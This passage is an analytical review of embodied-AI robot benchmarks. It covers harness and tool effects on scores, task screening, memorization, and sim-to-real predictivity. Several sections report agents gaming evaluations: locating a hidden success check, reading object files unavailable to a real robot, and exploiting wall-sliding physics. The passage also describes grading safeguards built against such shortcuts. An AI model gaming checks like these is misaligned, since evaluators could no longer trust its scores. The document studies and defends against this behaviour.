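Resets also let the agent learn hidden information from failed attempts without lasting damage. If a cup slips from the robot's grip, the agent learns something about the cup or the grip that it may not have been able to work out from the cameras. This narrows its belief, and restoring the saved state undoes the damage, whereas a real robot would be left with a broken cup. The 25-point gain therefore can't be attributed entirely to correcting clumsy movements.

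The effect of exact object states also has two sources. The command reports objects that are out of view, and it corrects the agent's estimates of objects the agent can see. Wang and colleagues found that the command helped most in scenes that are difficult to measure from camera images. A version that reported only the objects out of view would give a better estimate of how much partial observability lowers performance.

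### When knowing the position isn't enough

Stage graphs, like the earlier one for putting a tomato into a closed fridge, help locate where an attempt failed. Each failed attempt gets at most one failure stage. If something irreversible happened, such as a fall, the failure stage is usually the one where it happened. Otherwise, it is the stage with the earliest mistake that the agent never corrected.

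Wang and colleagues then calculated a failure rate for each type of stage:

Failure rate = attempts that failed at the stage ÷ attempts that reached it

Counting only the attempts that reached a stage matters because a robot that never opens the fridge cannot drop the tomato stored inside.

A stage counts as precise if it requires a tight fit, an exact position or path, or contact with a moving object. A coarse stage, such as putting something in a box or opening a door, leaves more room for error. Both had a failure rate of 22% in the Privileged setting. In the Standard setting, the rate rose to 56% for precise stages and 38% for coarse ones. Part of the difference arises because different attempts reached the stages in the two settings. Where the same agent reached the same stage in both, the rate rose by 25 percentage points for precise stages and 15 for coarse ones.

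In one stage that required precision, Claude Opus 5.5 had to fit the front guard onto a fan with a robotic hand. It succeeded with full access, but in the Standard setting it held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the fan's axis. The guard fits only within 5 degrees of the axis, and pushing harder moved the whole fan.

The next table combines the stages with the GPT-6 Astra experiment. It covers 188 tests that the agent had failed at a precise or coarse stage and gives the share solved in each later run. The first row is the earlier near-rerun without a success signal, which gives a rough estimate of how often a second attempt would succeed anyway.

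| Run | Failures at precise stages (91) | Failures at coarse stages (97) |
|---|---|---|
| No success signal | 19% | 14% |
| Exact object states | 21% | 34% |
| Unlimited resets | 36% | 44% |
| Both | 47% | 67% |
| Privileged setting | 73% | 60% |

Giving the agent exact object states more than doubled the share of failures it solved at coarse stages. At precise stages, it solved only two more of the 91 failures than in the run without a success signal. An agent may need little more than a box's location to drop something into it, but even with a peg's exact position, it still has to guide the peg into its hole. A perfect planner with poor control of its hands would also do much worse in the Standard setting at stages like these.

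### Why agents fail at the same stage

Different agents tended to fail a task at the same stage. When two of the eight agents failed the same Standard test, they did so at the same stage 61% of the time on average, compared with 37% expected by chance. The chance figure accounts for early stages causing more failures. When only the top three are compared, namely GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 56% and 31%.

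Agents also tended to fail most often at the same stage with and without full access. When tasks where the first stage was the most common failure in both settings are excluded, the most common failure stage matched in 57% of the remaining tasks, compared with 9% expected by chance. Hidden information therefore seems to make a hard stage harder more often than it creates a new obstacle at another stage.

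In one task, a robot had to catch a thrown ball in a cup, pour it into a slot and catch it again after it bounced off a ramp. All eight agents failed in the Standard setting, and seven of them made the first catch but not the second. Of those seven, four hit the slot or the ramp with the cup, two never got the ball out of the cup, and one still had the cup too high when the ball arrived. Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the ball could be caught for only about 1.3 to 1.6 seconds after it left the cup, and that straightening the cup took about 1.4 seconds. The agents may have had different plans, but they all had very little time to make the second catch.

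In 65% of the Standard tests that had a single most common failure stage, that stage was the first. This limits what the exam can show about long plans. If an agent can't get the first battery into the bin, its attempt gives little evidence of whether it would have remembered to look for the third.

### Planning while the world keeps moving

In the Realtime setting, a good plan can fail because the agent takes too long to think of it. Fifty-four tasks have both a Standard version, in which the simulation waits for the agent, and a Realtime version, in which it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of the Standard versions and 17 of the Realtime ones. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. Thirty-four of the Realtime versions were not solved by any agent, compared with 27 of the Standard ones.

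Agents in this setting usually wrote control programs, which had to include a response to whatever the sensors might show. This made them closer to a branching plan than a series of separate commands would be. In a badminton match, GPT-6 Astra's program tracked the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. The agent revised the program whenever play paused and won 11–4. The Realtime score therefore depends on planning ahead, programming and speed together. It covers only 54 tests, so one more success raises it by about two points.

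### What the gap between the settings measures

The drop from 77% to 30% combines the effects of hidden information, imprecise movement and lost second chances, so subtracting one result from the other doesn't give a planning score.

The two settings also require different kinds of plan. In the Privileged setting, the agent usually submits a fixed recording of actions, which the grading program replays without sensor readings. This works because the agent knows exactly how the scene begins and can search for a sequence that succeeds. In the Standard setting, a good plan has to include looking, checking and revising its actions. An agent could be excellent at finding a sequence by trial and error but poor at deciding when to look. GPT-6 Astra's 77% therefore shows that it could find a working solution to most of these tasks, but not how well it plans when information is missing.

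Missing or wrong information about objects probably causes many more failures than the failure labels indicate. The labels list perception as a cause in only 4% of failures in the Standard setting, but exact object states alone raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 17 points. GPT-6.1 Sol, the AI model that wrote most of the labels, had no access to the objects' true positions. It often couldn't distinguish a wrong estimate from a wrong movement, and "control" is the only cause given for 47% of all the failures analyzed. GPT-6.1 Sol also belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which could bias comparisons between agents.

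The success rates don't depend on these labels, but each agent made only one attempt per test, and the experiment with added advantages used only GPT-6 Astra. The effects in that experiment are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may differ for other models or for GPT-6 Astra in a different harness. Individual failures are less informative because 392 of the exam's 1,156 tasks have no reference solution, so some may be impossible in one or more settings.

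## What can raise or lower a score besides the agent's ability?

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the 456 main tests of the Embodied First Exam, the set of simulated robot tasks for coding agents. It solved 34% in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and 22% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The time limits and reasoning effort were the same in both, so about a third of its Codex score depended on the software around the model.

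They also switched harnesses for two other models. The table gives success rates in percent and marks each model's own harness with an asterisk.

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34* | 22 | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29 | 25 | 24* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 25* | not tested |

Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well in both harnesses, so a harness effect measured on one model doesn't necessarily apply to another. The size of GPT-6 Astra's drop is also uncertain, because an adapter may have caused part of it. Codex and Claude Code each support only their own company's message format, so Wang and colleagues used the adapter to translate for other companies' models. The adapter doesn't always lower scores, though, because Gemini 4 Argon did better with it in Codex than in its own harness.

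Gemini's results show that a harness can lower a score without affecting how well the model reasons. Google's content filter sometimes blocks a reply from Gemini, and Google's harness, Antigravity CLI, then ends the session. Codex instead resubmits the request, and Claude Code tells the model to continue. Attempts with a blocked reply succeeded only 5% of the time in Antigravity CLI, but about as often as usual in Claude Code.

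The filter had the largest effect in the Privileged setting, where agents have full access to the simulator. It cut off 108 of Gemini's failed attempts there, about half of its failures. Gemini solved 43% of the 391 Privileged tests, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5.5. Excluding those 108 attempts, Gemini's success rate would also be about 59%. This estimate is rough because the filter may have blocked unusually hard tasks, but most of the apparent gap between the two models could come from how one program handles a blocked reply.

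### Tools, step limits and success signals

The commands available to an agent can matter even more than the harness. EmbodiedBench, the earlier comparison of high-level and low-level actions, changed the tasks along with the actions. *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) tested four models on the same 100 tasks with a simulated robot arm, first with direct commands for moving and rotating the gripper, and then with only ready-made "skills", which included trained policies for actions such as grasping, programs that locate objects in an image, and written advice.

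When the models could use only skills, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 11% to 63%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell from 92% to 61%. All four models scored between 61% and 64%. The skills now limited performance, so the scores no longer showed which models could control the arm very well and which could hardly control it. When GPT-6 Astra could choose between skills and direct commands, its success rate recovered to 85%. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate also varied from 36% to 77% depending on which of five sets of skills it was given.

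*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) collects results on RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots, in a table where every row uses the same model, GPT-6 Astra.

| What GPT-6 Astra had to work with | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct control of the grippers and a written recipe for each task | 22.5% |
| The same recipes, experience from practice scenes and more reasoning effort | 37.8% |
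| A library of tools built on the benchmark's own tasks | 46.9% |
| A small set of general tools, with no help on particular tasks | 69.9% |
| The general tools and about a page of guidance per task | 85.0% |
| Demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps | 81.9% |

The table shows that GPT-6 Astra's score on RoboDojo means very little without a description of the setup. But it doesn't isolate the effect of each kind of help, because the evaluations also differed in other ways, such as the number of episodes.

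The step limit alone can determine whether a system scores well or badly. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a recount of the successes of one system that was allowed more steps than RoboDojo's normal limit. Only two of its 99 successes came within the normal limit, so its score dropped from 47.1% to 1.0%. Scores obtained with a longer limit belong on a separate leaderboard, though a longer limit is not unfair in itself.

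Some software also signals to the agent when it has succeeded. The agent can then keep trying until the signal appears, without having to judge for itself whether the task is done. When researchers hid the signal in 50 RoboDojo episodes, one system's average score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and another's from 42.0 to 26.1. But in the Embodied First Exam, GPT-6 Astra did about as well without the signal as with it. The effect evidently depends on the tasks and the system, so a result from one benchmark can't be used to correct scores on another.

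### Dropping the tasks that another model solved

Designers often remove easy tasks so that a benchmark can tell strong agents apart. Wang and colleagues arrived at the exam's 456 main tasks by leaving out those that a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved in a trial run, unless the designers of a group of tasks asked to keep them.

Dropping the tasks that one model solves can lower a related model's score more than an unrelated model's, because related models, such as GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, may find the same tasks easy. Suppose two agents each solve 50 of 100 tasks, and a relative of the first agent solves 30. The first agent solves all 30 of those tasks, and the second solves 20 of them. If the designers drop the 30 tasks, the first agent's success rate falls to 20 out of 70, or 29%, and the second's falls to 30 out of 70, or 43%, even though both did equally well on the full set.

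Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but don't measure its size. If it exists, it probably disadvantages GPT-6 Astra, which came first anyway, so the model's true lead could be larger than the published one. They could check by screening the tasks again with models from other families and seeing whether the gaps change.

Screening also changes what the average score measures. The main set includes 71 of the 100 household tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, but only two of the 64 tabletop tasks from LIBERO-MAX. GPT-6 Astra's 34% is therefore its success rate on a selection of hard tasks, not on robot tasks in general. GPT-6 Luna would be at a particular disadvantage on this set because screening removed most of the tasks it had solved, so a new model could beat it there without being better overall.

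### Succeeding without the ability being tested

To win the exam's soccer match, an agent needs a way to make its two humanoid robots walk. In the Privileged setting, agents won five of 16 matches. All five winners used the walking network that the simulator supplies for the opposing team, and none used a policy it had trained itself.

The Privileged setting tests whether an agent can produce a working solution by any means the simulator allows, so these agents didn't break any rules, and finding a useful network is a programming skill. But the wins aren't evidence that the agents could have built a walking controller. On the version of the match without a graphics processor, agents won three of eight matches in the Privileged setting and none of 20 in the settings where they couldn't read the simulator's files.

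Other shortcuts come from predictable questions. Embodied question answering originally required an agent to walk through a simulated house to answer questions such as what color an object was. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018), Anand and colleagues trained a simple model on the questions alone. It did at least as well as the best agents of the time, except when the agent started very close to the object. The model had learned which answers were common. High scores were therefore weak evidence that agents had found the object or even looked at it.

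A coding agent can raise its score by searching for the grading program. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes agents that found a hidden success check within a single session and read object files unavailable to a physical robot. Simulated physics can also allow shortcuts, such as sliding along walls. These shortcuts matter most when an agent moves to a real robot.

### Has the agent seen the test before?

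Trained robot policies provide the clearest evidence that familiarity with the tasks raises scores. LIBERO is a set of tabletop tasks that comes with demonstrations for training. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which two policies, OpenVLA and π0, averaged above 90% on the standard tasks but scored 0% on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the positions of objects or the task itself.

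A newer policy, π0.5, averaged 25% when the objects' positions changed but less than 1% when the task changed. It could sometimes reach for an object in a new place but could hardly ever follow a new instruction. The policies had been trained on the same tasks in nearly the same arrangements, which was enough to make their scores a poor guide to performance on other tasks or arrangements. This can happen even if no test episodes leaked into the training data.

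On RoboCasa365, a kitchen benchmark, the trained policy RLDX-1 succeeded in only 5.0% of multi-step tasks that were new to it, more likely because it had not practiced them than because they were harder. Chu and colleagues tested a coding agent without robot training on the same benchmark. It scored 28.1% on the new tasks and 26.3% on the ones that trained policies had practiced, so the new tasks were probably not much harder in themselves.

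It is harder to tell what is familiar to a language model, because its training data may include a public benchmark's code, scenes, discussions and solutions. Of the exam's 1,156 tasks, 745 come from existing benchmarks. Wang and colleagues write that results on these tasks may partly reflect memorized solutions. They removed the original demonstrations and expert policies from the agent's computer and turned off web search, but they could not remove anything from a model's training data.

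A memorized solution could help an agent use a simulator's grasping command or assemble a shelf in the right order, but it would probably help less with estimating the position of a particular mug from a camera image. A direct test of memorization would compare each model's scores on the public tasks and on new versions with different objects and positions but similar difficulty. The exam also has 411 tasks written for it, but these test different skills, so a lower score on them wouldn't prove that a model had memorized the others.

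Agents can also become familiar with a benchmark by practicing just before a test. In one experiment that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites, an agent had access to the success check while it developed a skill on one RoboDojo task. Its score on that task rose from 0 to 80, but its scores on two of four other tasks didn't improve.

Chu and colleagues report three facts about each system they compare: whether it trained on robot demonstrations, whether it gained experience before the test, and whether it could use the success check during the test. On LIBERO-PRO, a system called Harness VLA had all three advantages and scored 82.4%. Their own system, with Claude Opus 5, had none and scored 87.0%. Harness VLA used an older Claude model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the advantages affected the score, but readers can see that the two systems scored under different conditions.

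### Checks against shortcuts, and their cost

The simplest check is to run an agent that shouldn't be able to succeed. A blind baseline receives the task without any images, and a random baseline chooses its actions by chance. Both measure how much of a score an agent can get without the ability in question. One way to adjust for a blind baseline is

Adjusted score = (score − baseline) ÷ (100 − baseline)

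Claude Opus 4.5 completed 76.5% of the household tasks in AsgardBench with pictures and 36.1% without them. Its adjusted score is the 40.4 points it gained divided by the 63.9 points it could have gained, or 63%. If it can still complete every task with pictures that it completed without them, then pictures allowed it to complete 63% of the tasks it had failed.

Wang and colleagues require every task to fail when the robot does nothing. For the 686 tasks that have a full reference solution, that solution must pass. They also tell an agent to try to pass each new group of tasks without solving them. If it passes even one, they fix the grading program before adding the group to the exam.

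They also keep the grading program out of the agent's reach. In the Standard setting, the simulator runs on a separate system and checks the state of the simulated world rather than relying on the agent's claim to have finished. In the Privileged setting, grading takes place in a fresh copy of the simulator, so an agent that edited its own copy to put a tomato in the fridge would gain nothing. This would not have prevented the soccer wins, because the robots really did win. To test whether agents can build a walking controller, the designers would have to remove the opponent's network.

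Hidden test scenes help against memorization only while they stay hidden, and publishing detailed results makes that harder. Wang and colleagues published every attempt, which lets other researchers check their findings but also means future models can be trained on the working solutions. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, a survey by Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), therefore counts regularly replacing hidden tests among the costs of maintaining a benchmark.

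AI models can now write tasks, build scenes and label data, but Lai and colleagues conclude that this often shifts the work and expense of making a benchmark instead of removing them. Someone still has to check that each generated task is possible, its instructions are clear, and its success rule accepts the right outcomes. A simulator update can mean repeating some of these checks. Their comparison of working hours, computing time and budgets is only qualitative, because few benchmark papers report them.

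At list prices, GPT-6 Astra's attempts in the Standard setting cost an average of $27.10 each, so one pass through the 456 tests costs about $12,400. Running three passes to see how much the results vary would cost about $37,000, and testing a second harness would double the cost. This may be one reason many published scores come from a single run in a single setup.

### Should a benchmark test the model or the whole system?

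A harness effect is arguably not a distortion, because nobody uses a model without software around it. If a content filter ends a household robot's session, the chore is left undone even if the model could have done it. For someone who plans to use Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity CLI, its 24% score in that harness is more useful than its 29% in Codex. Such a user may also care about price. On another robot benchmark, RoboLab, GPT-6 Astra scored 66.3% when prompted directly and 74.8% in a longer agentic session, but the cost per success rose from $1.96 to $36.40.

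This argument works for choosing a product but not for measuring the progress of models. If a score rises from 22% to 34% in a year, the cause could be a better model or, as GPT-6 Astra's results show, the same model in a different harness. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends using the same harness to compare models and the same model to compare harnesses, and labeling any other comparison as one between complete systems. By this standard, the exam's main ranking compares systems, because its eight models ran in four harnesses. A RoboDojo comparison comes closer to isolating the model, because both models had the same commands available. A model from the previous generation scored 0.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5%.

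A comparison that uses one harness for every model can still favor some models. Among the three models that Wang and colleagues tested in both Codex and Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra came first in Codex and last in Claude Code, although its three-point deficit in Claude Code could be due to chance. A harness may work best with the model its developers designed it for. Testing models in several harnesses shows whether their ranking depends on the harness.

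Readers need to know the conditions of any comparison. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes attaching a "harness card" to every result. The card would list the versions of the model and harness, the prompts and tools, the information available to the agent, and any human help. It would also state how many times the researchers ran the test and whether the simulation paused while the model was computing.

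## Does success in simulation predict success on a real robot?

A simulator can rank agents correctly without predicting how often they will succeed on a real robot. Suppose three agents succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated episodes, and in 40%, 30% and 20% of real ones. The simulated ranking is correct, but every simulated score is 50 percentage points too high. The ranking is enough for a laboratory that uses the simulator to choose between agents, but a household that wants to know how often a robot will put the dishes away needs an accurate score.

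### One room and its simulated copy

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) tested the same PointNav policies in a real room and in 3D scans of it. The room, 6.5 by 10 m, was set up with three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, each scanned separately. The robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine that the Habitat Challenge later used as the model for its simulated robot. Nine policies, which differed in their camera input or in the simulator settings used to train them, each attempted five routes per arrangement, three times per route, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took under a minute.

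They summarized the results with the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between simulated and real scores:

SRCC = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) ÷ √(Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²)

Here sᵢ is the score of policy *i* in simulation, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies. The coefficient is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and about 0 if the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones. It is 1 for the three agents above, so a high coefficient doesn't mean the simulated and real scores are similar in size.

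Kadian and colleagues first used nearly the same simulator settings as the 2019 Habitat competition, then looked for settings that better predicted results on the real robot.

| | Competition settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Coefficient for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average simulated SPL (the real average was 0.57) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

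Under the competition settings, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated episode, but their success rates on a real robot varied widely. Simulated scores this close together can't predict which policy will do better on a robot, which is one reason the first coefficient is so low.

The tuning involved only two settings. One controlled whether an agent that hit a wall slid along it, and the other added random errors to the agent's movements. Of the 22 combinations, the most predictive had no sliding and no movement errors. Real robots make movement errors, so a more realistic simulator isn't necessarily more predictive. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the errors didn't match the conditions in the room.

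The tuned coefficients are probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same policies and room that they then used to report the improvement. The coefficients are also imprecise. With only nine policies, a coefficient of 0.844 has a 95% range of roughly 0.41 to 0.97. A fairer check would apply the tuned settings to new policies in a new room.

The position estimates from the robot's own sensors were off by about 40 cm, twice the 20 cm limit for success, so the researchers replaced its arm with a laser scanner that cut the error to about 7 cm. Without the scanner, the robot would probably have fallen further short of its simulated score.

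### How sliding along walls raised scores

In the 2019 Habitat simulator, an agent that walked into a wall slid along it, like a video game character. Several other simulators worked the same way. Sliding makes steering easier for a person, but trained policies learned to exploit it.

The program measured each step as a straight line from the agent's old position to its new one. If the agent slid around an obstacle during the step, that line could cut through the obstacle, so the agent could get credit for a shorter route than any it could have taken. A LoCoBot can't slide like this because its bump sensors stop it when it touches something.

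Switching off sliding in a larger set of simulated buildings lowered the average SPL of three policies trained with sliding from 0.61 to 0.34. It also lowered the average for the six policies trained without sliding, from 0.63 to 0.46, so a policy could benefit from sliding during a test without having been trained with it.

In Kadian and colleagues' tests in a real room, the three policies trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61, slightly better than the 0.55 of the other six, although they write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. The groups also differed in how much movement error they had trained with, and the room was small, so this isn't evidence that sliding is harmless. But it does suggest that sliding harmed the simulator's predictions more than it harmed the policies. Deitke and colleagues report that the organizers of the Habitat competition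 redesigned its PointNav task in response to the study.

Using a scanned copy of the test room as the simulation removes most differences in layout and furniture, which a robot in someone's home would also face. *Out of the Box* (2021) took navigation policies trained in simulation, ran them on a LoCoBot in real places they had never seen, and found that the policies could adapt. This is evidence that the skill transfers, but without a matching simulated test, the result doesn't show how accurately simulated scores predict real ones.

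### From wheels to robot arms

A robot arm is harder to simulate than a wheeled base because its success depends on how objects behave when it touches them. SIMPLER, released in 2024, extended paired testing to manipulation by building simulated versions of existing tests on real arms.

A more recent benchmark, *MolmoSpaces* (2026), compares its simulated scores with real results from RoboArena, a project that evaluates policies on physical robots. For picking up objects, the correlation with the results of 752 real tasks was 0.96. The rank correlation was 0.98, meaning the policies ranked in almost the same order in simulation as on real robots.

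The precision of the correlation depends on how many policies the researchers compare, because each policy contributes one data point however many times the robot tries. The 752 tasks make the real scores more precise but don't add data points. A high correlation is also easier to get when some policies are much better than others. The result is therefore good evidence that a simulator can separate strong picking policies from weak ones, but weaker evidence that it can identify the better of two nearly equal policies.

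*MolmoSpaces* also found positive correlations for opening and closing things, but these estimates are less certain because fewer real episodes were available. Their larger margins of error don't mean that opening a drawer transfers worse than picking up a cup.

The wording of instructions can also weaken such comparisons. In simulation, the π family of robot policies did better with phrases common in DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations. If the instruction is "pick up the mug" in simulation and "grab the cup" in the real test, part of the difference between the scores may come from the wording rather than the physics.

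### Where the 77-point gap comes from

The Chinese press has reported a much more pessimistic figure. 科技日报's *具身智能机器人沪上接受“大考”* (2026), an article in *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the same robots' success rate differs by as much as 77 percentage points between simulation and real homes. It credits the figure to a Chinese industry report on robot data. Three months earlier, 钟's *具身智能的数据墙* (2026), an article on the technology site IT168, reported a similar gap, with success rates of 89.4% in simulation and 12% in real homes.

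Both numbers appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI. They are the best scores on two benchmarks, 89.4% on RLBench and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, and neither comes from a real robot. The difference between them is exactly 77.0 points, which is very probably where the claim began.

| | RLBench | BEHAVIOR-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Where the test takes place | Simulation | Simulation |
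| Tasks | 18 short tasks, such as stacking objects | Long household chores in several rooms |
| Best system | EquAct | Robot Learning Collective's entry |
| Success rate | 89.4% | 12.4% |

The AI Index says in its highlights that robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", so readers can easily mistake this simulation result for a real-world one. The same chapter later describes the homes as simulated. The tasks are real in the sense that designers chose them by asking people which chores they wanted robots to do.

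The 77-point difference is therefore between different systems on different tasks, and most of it probably reflects how much harder long chores are than short ones. The actual drop from a simulated home to a real one could be larger or smaller. Measuring it would require testing the same robot on the same chores, with the same success rule, in both.

### Language models on physical robots

Few tests of language-model agents come close to that design. Artificial Analysis tested models on physical robot arms in October 2026, in a study called AA-Robotics v0.1, and followed it a month later with its test on a simulated humanoid. The humanoid has to walk, look around and use two hands, which the arms did not. A model that did better on one test than on the other might just be better suited to that robot's body. To measure transfer, Artificial Analysis would need to simulate the arms and repeat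 the October tasks in that simulation.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) includes both a simulated four-legged robot and a real one, the Unitree Go2, which makes it a better starting point for this question. In Project Fetch, another experiment with a robot dog, Anthropic found that its latest Claude models could do much of the work by themselves but still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

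Other, indirect comparisons can show whether a change that lowers scores in simulation also lowers them on real robots, but not whether the drop is the same size. One such change is requiring more precision. In the Embodied First Exam, agents that had only the robot's sensors failed more often at precise stages than at coarse ones. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅), reports a much sharper contrast on a physical arm. GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. Even with so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at about 75% to 100% for the bowl and 1% to 32% for the slot.

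These results may already be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis of robot benchmarks, found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds of success within three months.

The commands available to a model also affect its success both in simulation and on a real robot. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on the simulated arm of Embodied Skill Bench when it could use only ready-made skills. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a test by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection test when it worked out movements from camera images, but in only 25% of attempts at a simpler test when it had to choose predefined movements from written descriptions. The tasks and skills differ too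 much to compare the sizes of the two drops, but ready-made movements limited the model's performance in both cases.

Real objects also keep moving while the model chooses its next action, as in the Realtime setting of the Embodied First Exam. Toloka had to adjust its setup for GPT-6 Astra's delays. A score from a simulation that pauses while the model chooses should predict real-world success better for tasks with a block resting on a table than for tasks with a ball in flight.

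### Which abilities should transfer best?

Searching a building, remembering where things are and putting steps in the right order depend mostly on facts that a simulator can represent well. A closed drawer hides its contents both in simulation and in reality, and a dirty plate needs washing before someone can serve food on it. Physical contact is harder to simulate. Whether a cup slips depends on friction, the shape of the robot's fingers and how hard they press, and a small error in any of these can turn a success into a failure. Liquids and cloth are harder still because they change shape as they move.

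The best evidence for the first half of this argument comes from demonstrations. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Astra model guided a real Unitree G1 humanoid around a kitchen it had never seen. The robot first explored the room and saved images and laser measurements, which the model used to build a simulated copy. When a person later asked for medicine, the robot used its saved images to find the right drawer, opened it and handed the medicine over. It also cleared away coffee bags and spoiled cartons in several trips.

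The system's model chose where to go and what to do next, while ready-made skills handled walking, grasping and opening drawers. No one had trained the system in that kitchen. The demonstration shows that exploration, spatial memory and task order can work together on a real robot, but two successful tasks don't establish how often they will, or whether a model that explores well in a benchmark would also do well in this kitchen.

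Checking and correcting should also help an agent transfer to a real robot. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image, with good results after five rounds. According to 虎嗅, the model watched its progress through a camera as it painted. Unlike a fixed recording of movements, an agent that can see a misplaced brushstroke can compensate for an inaccurate arm.

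In the Embodied First Exam, agents usually submit such a recording in the Privileged setting, which Wang and colleagues intend as an approximate upper limit and a source of training data. They designed the Standard setting to resemble a real robot's conditions, so its scores are a more sensible starting point for predicting success on a real robot, although neither setting has a matching real test.

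The evidence about contact, liquids and cloth is harder to interpret, because most of it shows only that these tasks are difficult in simulation. Wang and colleagues found the highest failure rates at stages where the robot has to change a material or move its own body. In the simulated humanoid test, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes across all the models, and no laundry ended up in the machine.

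*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), describes a similar pattern on RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark. Four leading language models beat specialist robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse than a specialist policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

A task can be hard in simulation and still transfer well. If an agent fails to load the washing machine both in simulation and in reality, the simulator has predicted the real result correctly. Transfer would be poor if agents folded towels well in simulation but badly in reality, or the other way round. Stanford HAI reports that policies from the company Physical Intelligence fold laundry on several kinds of real robot. Those policies were trained for robot control, unlike the language models in the humanoid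 test, so their success doesn't show that the simulated laundry is unrealistic. But it is a reason not to treat the language models' score of zero as a limit on what real robots can do.

Some failures that look like problems with physical contact also come from a lack of knowledge. In RoboColiseum, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a written hint to hold it by the handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands. Both this kind of mistake and its correction could easily carry over to a real kitchen.

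Other contact problems depend on the hardware. At a robot competition in Shanghai in 2026, robots had to do a shop assistant's work with real shelves and goods. A retail employee told 科技日报 that many humanoid robots have grippers with poor force feedback, which makes it hard for them to handle soft packages such as cartons and drink bottles. A simulator that treats a carton as a rigid box would not reproduce this problem. Researchers could measure its effect by testing the same gripper on rigid and soft packages, in simulation and in a shop, and checking whether the gap between simulated and real success is larger for the soft ones.

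## How have navigation scores changed since 2019?

PointNav (walking to given coordinates) and ObjectNav (finding any object of a named kind) have the longest record of progress in the field. The table gives leading results from the Habitat competitions. Most come from Deitke and colleagues, but *Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021) reports the 2021 ObjectNav result, and *IPPON* (Qu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 result.

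| Year | Task | Conditions | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | PointNav | Perfect position sensor, depth camera | – | 0.948 |
| 2020 | PointNav | No position sensor, noisy movement and sensing | 28% | 0.21 |
| 2021 | PointNav | Same as 2020 | 96% | 0.74 |
| 2021 | ObjectNav | Matterport3D buildings, 21 kinds of object | 24% | 0.06 |
| 2022 | ObjectNav | HM3D buildings, 6 kinds of object | 60% | 0.30 |
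| 2023 | ObjectNav | 6 kinds of object, continuous movement | 59% | 0.28 |

The organizers changed the tests several times, and much of the change in these scores comes from those revisions rather than from the agents. For example, PointNav scores fell in 2020 because the task got harder.

### How agents solved PointNav twice

The 2019 winner combined trained networks with conventional robot software. *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (Chaplot, 2021) describes a system of this type that entered the competition under the name Arnold. One network builds a map from the camera images and estimates the robot's position. A second network picks a distant point on the map, a conventional planner finds a route there, and a third network chooses the individual moves.

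*DD-PPO* (2019) showed that an agent could navigate without a map or a planner if it had enough training. It trained "near-perfect" PointNav agents on 2.5 billion camera frames, about 33 times the 75 million steps that Savva and colleagues had used a few months earlier. The method makes this practical by running simulations on many graphics processors at once and combining their updates to the agent after every round.

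But these agents had a sensor that gave their exact position. After Kadian and colleagues' study, the organizers removed this sensor, added noise and changed what happened when the robot hit a wall. The winning SPL fell to 0.21.

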